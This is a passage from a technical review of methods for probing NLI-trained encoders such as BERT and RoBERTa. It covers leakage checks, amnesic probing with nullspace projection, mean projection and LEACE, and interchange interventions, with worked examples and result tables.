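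Searching the training data for test pairs checks for the most direct form of leakage. An exact search can find copied pairs, especially if it ignores capitalization and punctuation. It will miss altered examples such as those of Kim and colleagues, who changed a preposition or added a negation to existing MultiNLI pairs. A broader search for shared sentences or long runs of words could find the original pairs. It should also record whether the labels appeared with the text, since an encoder may have been trained on the sentences without the labels.

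Even a perfect search for test pairs in the training data would not detect that an encoder had trained on all of MultiNLI's other examples or on SNLI, because those pairs differ from the test pairs. Detecting those cases requires a full list of training datasets, which should include each dataset's name, the splits used, and whether training used the labels. The list should also cover the model from which training started, because an encoder fine-tuned only on search queries may have begun as an NLI-trained sentence encoder.

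The simplest control in a study of pretraining is to probe the original pretrained model, before any fine-tuning or sentence-level training. If only a later version is available, its NLI score can still show that entailment is readable from the vectors, but attributing that to pretraining requires the matched comparison.

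## Tests of whether the model uses what the probe finds

Comparing matched encoders can show which part of training made entailment readable from a vector, but not whether a model uses that information to predict a label. For example, the probes in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* could recover the entailment label from word positions even in layer 12. The model can't use it there, because the classifier takes only the classification token's vector as input and no later layer can carry information from the words to that token.

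In most cases, the probed vector does feed into the output, so it is less clear whether the model uses the property the probe finds. A researcher can test this by training an encoder on a task where the property is useless and checking whether a probe still finds it, or by changing the vector and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Properties the task can't reward

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built tasks of the first kind from MultiNLI. They kept only the pairs in which both sentences have a past-tense main verb. Since tense never varies in this subset, it can't help predict the label. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects, which gave training sets of 43,178 to 102,452 pairs.

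They trained sentence encoders on each subset, and on random samples of MultiNLI of the same size. They then froze the encoders and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the property. The probe's training and test sentences had different target words, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. One encoder (CBOW) adds up the word vectors, and the others are recurrent networks (BiLSTMs) that use the average, the maximum or the last of their states, so none is a transformer. The table gives the probe's accuracy on tense, where guessing scores 50%.

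| Encoder | Pretrained word vectors, tense varies (%) | Pretrained, past tense only (%) | Random word vectors, tense varies (%) | Random, past tense only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.4 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| BiLSTM, last | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |

With pretrained word vectors, the probe recovered tense about equally well whether or not tense could have helped the encoder. Across all three properties, the largest drop was 2.6 points. The rules that sorted the sentences agreed with SentEval's tense labels only 89% of the time, so the control probably included some present-tense sentences, but a few stray examples would hardly explain scores this close.

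Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on all of MultiNLI from random word vectors instead, the averaging BiLSTM's tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. BERT starts NLI training with far more than word vectors, and Merchant and colleagues found that token-level information survives that training almost intact. A probe may therefore find grammatical properties in an NLI-trained BERT only because the training did not remove them.

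An encoder trained from scratch can also pick up information that is useless for its task. In a synthetic test, the premise and hypothesis were strings of letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if both began with the same letter, a or b. The letter c was inserted at random into half of the strings. A BiLSTM learned the task perfectly, and a new classifier detected c from its vectors with 90.3% accuracy. Smaller encoders solved the task equally well but retained less information about c.

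Ravichander and colleagues then tried to remove the noise by training the encoder against an opposing classifier that predicted c. In one setting, the opposing classifier's accuracy fell to chance (49.4%), but a newly trained classifier scored 94.5%, so the encoder still held the information even though the first classifier could no longer detect it.

These experiments prove that a probe can score high even when the property it detects is useless. They don't show whether the encoders trained on ordinary MultiNLI used tense. Researchers have to intervene in the model to find that out.

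### Nullspace projection in two dimensions

One intervention is to delete the property from the vector. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used method for this, iterative nullspace projection, which uses the probe's weights to determine what to delete.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and a linear probe for some two-way property has the weights w = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one. To keep the example simple, the probe has no constant term. For the vector x = (3, 1), the method works as follows:

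1. Calculate the probe's score, w · x = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.
2. Subtract the part of x that lies along w: x − (w · x)w = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08).
3. Do the same to every other vector. All of them now score exactly 0, so the probe can't distinguish them.
4. Train a new probe on the changed vectors. If it still beats guessing, repeat the procedure with its weights.

The vectors that score 0 form the probe's nullspace, here the line through the origin at right angles to w. Step 2 moves each vector to the nearest point on that line. The procedure must be repeated because several directions can carry the same information, and one probe might not use them all.

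In two dimensions, a second round would turn every vector into (0, 0), deleting all other information along with the property. A BERT-base vector has 768 dimensions, so it can lose more directions, but each round removes one for a two-way property and up to one per label for a property with more labels.

The method removes only what a linear probe can find. Ravfogel and colleagues ran it for 35 rounds to remove gender associations from GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting those associations fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

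### Amnesic probing of BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this deletion in *Amnesic Probing* to test what BERT relies on. They removed a property from BERT's last-layer vectors, fed the result to its word-prediction layer and measured the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The input included the words to be predicted, so accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

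| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

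Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but deleting that information did not harm word prediction. They conclude that probe accuracy doesn't indicate how important a property is to the model. They report almost no correlation between accuracy and importance, but they compared only six properties, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

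The number of deleted directions predicts the loss of accuracy better, since ranking the properties in the table by either one gives the same order. Deleting dependencies removed 738 of 768 dimensions, so the collapse in accuracy is weak evidence about dependencies in particular. The researchers also gave the model the correct value of the deleted property and retrained the output layer. They call this a selectivity control, but it differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. For parts of speech, accuracy returned to about the original level or above. For dependencies it reached only 73.8%, so the procedure had deleted other useful information too.

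Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For dependencies and fine-grained parts of speech, random deletion now did more damage than deleting the property, so the test no longer supported any conclusion about either.

They compared it with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such step prevents a linear classifier from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property while changing the vectors as little as possible.

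Mean projection deleted 41 directions to remove dependency information, which lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%. Deleting 41 random directions left accuracy at 94.0%. Removing dependency information with LEACE instead lowered it to 86.8%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored almost all of the lost accuracy by supplying the correct labels. These results are much better evidence that BERT uses dependency information, though the effect is much smaller than the original experiment suggested.

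### Deleting the entailment label

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, applied amnesic probing to the final classification token of BERT and RoBERTa models trained on NLI. They chose examples whose premise and hypothesis differ in only one noun phrase, so the label depends only on how the two phrases are related and whether the context preserves or reverses that relation. "A dog is running" entails "An animal is running" because "animal" is more general than "dog". "No" reverses the direction, so "No animal is running" entails "No dog is running".

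The table gives the results of deleting the word relation and deleting the entailment label. HELP is a dataset designed to teach models this kind of reasoning.

| Model | Task accuracy (%) | Probe for word relation, before and after (%) | Change in task accuracy (points) | Probe for entailment label, before and after (%) | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI and HELP | 79.8 | 80.6 → 40.2 | +0.06 | 78.1 → 40.6 | −1.57 |
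| RoBERTa-large, double fine-tuning | 80.2 | 62.7 → 26.2 | +0.11 | 82.8 → 57.9 | −16.53 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 57.4 | 80.4 → 34.8 | +8.99 | 73.6 → 58.3 | +0.10 |
| BERT-base, SNLI and HELP | 45.9 | 59.5 → 40.4 | +0.28 | 47.1 → 47.4 | 0.00 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 49.4 | 60.3 → 25.1 | +1.05 | 42.4 → 42.2 | 0.00 |

In the first model, deleting the word relation lowered the probe's accuracy by 40 points but left task accuracy practically unchanged. Deleting both the relation and the type of context changed task accuracy by only 0.32 points. Under amnesic probing, the first result would mean that the model doesn't use the relation, but the label can't be determined without it, and this model is right about 80% of the time.

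The results for the entailment label are even stranger, because a classifier that predicts the label must use information about it, yet only one model lost much accuracy after the deletion procedure. The two BERT models add little evidence, since a probe could barely predict the label from their vectors even before the deletion, which left the procedure almost nothing to remove.

### Why accuracy may not fall

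Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the method deletes too little. The properties they study have only two or three labels, so each round removes few directions from a vector of 1,024 numbers in RoBERTa-large, and the remaining directions may contain the same information in another form. Their random control helps little here, because deleting small numbers of random directions never affected accuracy. But the small number of directions can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2025 experiment on word prediction, deleting 12 well-chosen directions for coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's score by seven points.

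After the entailment label was deleted from the first model's vectors, new linear probes scored 40.6%, but the model's own classifier still scored 78.2% on the same vectors. If that classifier were linear, it would itself be a successful linear probe, and the deletion would have failed. Rozanova and colleagues describe the final layer as linear, but RoBERTa's usual classifier has a dense layer and a tanh before its output layer. If they changed the vector before the dense layer, the classifier could have used nonlinear information that the procedure leaves in place. If they changed it after the tanh, the new probes must have missed linear information that was still there.

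The layer at which the word relation is deleted may also matter. By the last layer, the model may already have used the relation, together with the context, to work out the label. The relation would then be left over in the final vector, and deleting it there would have no effect. This could explain the results for the word relation but not those for the label.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many predictions a deletion changes. If a deletion corrects 100 predictions and spoils 100 others, accuracy stays the same. Deleting the word relation raised the plain MultiNLI model's accuracy by nine points, so that deletion must have changed many of the model's answers.

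*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) avoided both problems by replacing the pair of nouns in the input text, keeping the context, and counting how many predictions changed. The figures in the first column should be high and those in the second low.

| Model | Prediction changed when it should (%) | Prediction changed when it shouldn't (%) |
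|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI and HELP | 75.4 | 27.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 35.0 | 34.1 |

The RoBERTa model trained on HELP clearly depends on the relation between the nouns, so the near-zero effect of deleting that relation from the final vector was misleading. A probe could predict the relation from BERT-base's final vector with 60.3% accuracy, about twice the rate of guessing, but the relation had almost no influence on BERT-base's answers.

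When the researchers replaced the context instead, the plain MultiNLI model changed its answer no more often when the label should reverse than when it shouldn't. A model that follows the word relation and ignores negation is wrong whenever negation reverses the label. That may be why deleting the relation raised the MultiNLI model's accuracy.

### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues learned so little from deletion that they also ran the test in reverse. Their "mnestic" probing keeps the directions that the probes found and deletes everything else. In the two-dimensional example, x = (3, 1) becomes (w · x)w = (1.56, 2.08), the part that nullspace projection removes. They added the directions round by round and fed each partial vector to the model's classifier.

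Task accuracy rose sharply at once with directions chosen for the entailment label, or for the combination of word relation and context. It rose almost as fast with directions for the word relation alone. It didn't rise much faster with directions for the type of context than with random ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the context directions matter to the classifier.

The comparison with random directions is essential because restoring enough of the vector, whatever the directions, returns accuracy to its original level. The comparison is also noisy, since as few as three random directions sometimes gave the full model's accuracy and sometimes far less. A single random draw could therefore make any property look irrelevant. The probes' directions stood out because accuracy rose steadily as they were restored, but erratically with random ones. The gain may still come from something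 correlated with the property, since a direction that predicts the word relation can also carry information about the label.

### Swapping vectors between inputs

Deletion is also hard to define when the property is a relation. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods of explaining language models, applies LEACE only to a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can be absent. It calls erasure ill-defined for properties such as gender or occupation, which have no value that means "absent". Entailment labels have the same problem, since every premise and hypothesis stand in some relation. A researcher can instead replace the relation with the one from another sentence pair.

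In an interchange intervention, the model processes a base input, but at one position and layer the researcher replaces the model's vector with the one it produced there for a source input. The rest of the computation continues as usual. If the vector encodes the property and the model uses it, the answer should change as it would if the property had changed.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* introduced the test for NLI with MoNLI, a set of 2,678 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ by one noun, and about half the pairs contain "not". A BERT trained only on SNLI scored 94.4% on pairs without "not" and 2.2% on pairs with it, so it almost always answered as if "not" were absent. After further training on negated examples, it scored 90.0% on negated pairs with new nouns.

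A simple algorithm solves MoNLI. It works out which noun is more general, stores the result, and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". The experiment tests whether BERT does the same by replacing a vector from one sentence pair with the corresponding vector from another pair, the source. For example, "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". If the source is a pair whose second noun is more general, such as "taxi" and "car", and the swapped vector stores the relation between the nouns, BERT should change its answer from entailment to neutral.

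Probes had found the relation at 34 of the 36 tested combinations of layer and position. The researchers chose one promising location, the hypothesis noun at layer 3, and made about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicts. The four largest they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. A group larger than 20 would almost never occur by chance. But the largest group is less than 4% of the dataset and contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, so the match with the algorithm is partial.

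*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to MQNLI, a dataset of template sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT scored 88.5% on it, and a recurrent baseline scored 46.3%. The researchers took 1,000 examples that the model had labelled correctly and swapped vectors between all of them. They counted a group only if at least one swap should change the label, because otherwise a location that has no effect on the label would pass.

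For most phrases, BERT behaved on large groups of examples as if it computed the relation between the matching phrases in premise and hypothesis. The baseline's groups were much smaller. The best location for the object phrase was above the adjective in the premise, at layer 4. Probes found the same relation at nearly every location, even after a control task's score was subtracted, while swaps worked at only a few. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes using swaps during training to teach BERT to represent these relations fully.

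### Swapping part of the classification token

Replacing a whole vector also replaces everything else in it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore swapped only some directions of the classification token's vector, in a BERT trained on MultiNLI and then on MoNLI. If h_b is the base vector and h_s the source vector, the new vector is

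h′ = h_b + RᵀMR(h_s − h_b).

R rotates the 768-dimensional vector, M keeps k of the rotated numbers and sets the rest to zero, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. Training adjusts R until the swaps have the predicted effects, while BERT stays frozen. The score is the share of swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

| Property assumed to be in the token (k = 256) | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
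|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word relation, separately | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Word relation alone | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of the premise noun | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

At layer 9, one set of 256 directions behaved exactly like the word relation and another exactly like negation. Individual positions in the vector did much worse, scoring about 0.5.

Geiger and colleagues then split the 256 directions for the word relation almost perfectly (0.98) into one part for the premise noun and one for the hypothesis noun. The token therefore seems to store the two nouns separately at this layer, and BERT must compare them later. A probe for the word relation could succeed here by learning which nouns go together, and its score would look like evidence that BERT had already compared them.

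Training the rotation also brings back the problem of overly powerful probes. The scores in the table are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train R. In a separate check on a small network with random weights, the same search could make swaps succeed more often than chance when the hidden layer was much larger than the input.

Even a successful swap may work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes such a case with three coordinates. The first distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, the second can affect the output but is normally inactive, and the third distinguishes the inputs and normally decides the output. In an example with invented numbers, the answer is yes if 2 × (second) + (third) is above zero. The base vector (−1, 0, −1) gives no and the source vector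 (1, 0, 1) gives yes. Swapping only along the direction (1, 1, 0) turns the base vector into (0, 1, −1), which gives yes. The answer changes as predicted, but only because the swap activated the second coordinate while leaving the third at −1.

### What each test can establish

The table shows how the three interventions change the same vector, again using x = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The source vector has a score of −1 along w.

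| Test | x becomes | What a clear effect shows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | (1.44, −1.08) | the answer depends on something in the deleted directions | the deletion also removes correlated information, or leaves nonlinear information behind |
| Retention | (1.56, 2.08) | the kept directions are enough for the classifier | random directions can also be enough |
| Swap | (0.84, −1.88) | a different value changes the answer in the predicted way | the swap may act through a route the model doesn't normally use |

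Removing information tests whether it is necessary, and keeping only that information tests whether it is sufficient. If a model has several copies of the same information, a single copy can be sufficient without being necessary. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) draws the same distinction for whole tokens. It sets one token's vector to zero to test necessity, sets all the others to zero to test sufficiency, and uses swaps as a separate test.

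A swap is the best of the three tests for a claim about how a model gets from words to an entailment label, because it has to produce a particular new answer, while almost any damage can lower accuracy. It is also the hardest to run, since the researcher needs an explicit algorithm and sentences regular enough to show what the new answer should be. MoNLI and MQNLI meet these requirements, but most MultiNLI pairs don't. For those pairs, removal is easier to apply, preferably with mean projection or LEACE, several random controls and a count of changed predictions.

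All three tests need a model that already gives an NLI answer, so researchers can't use them to study entailment in plain pretrained BERT. Researchers can run the tests on a BERT trained on NLI, but the results then apply only to that model.
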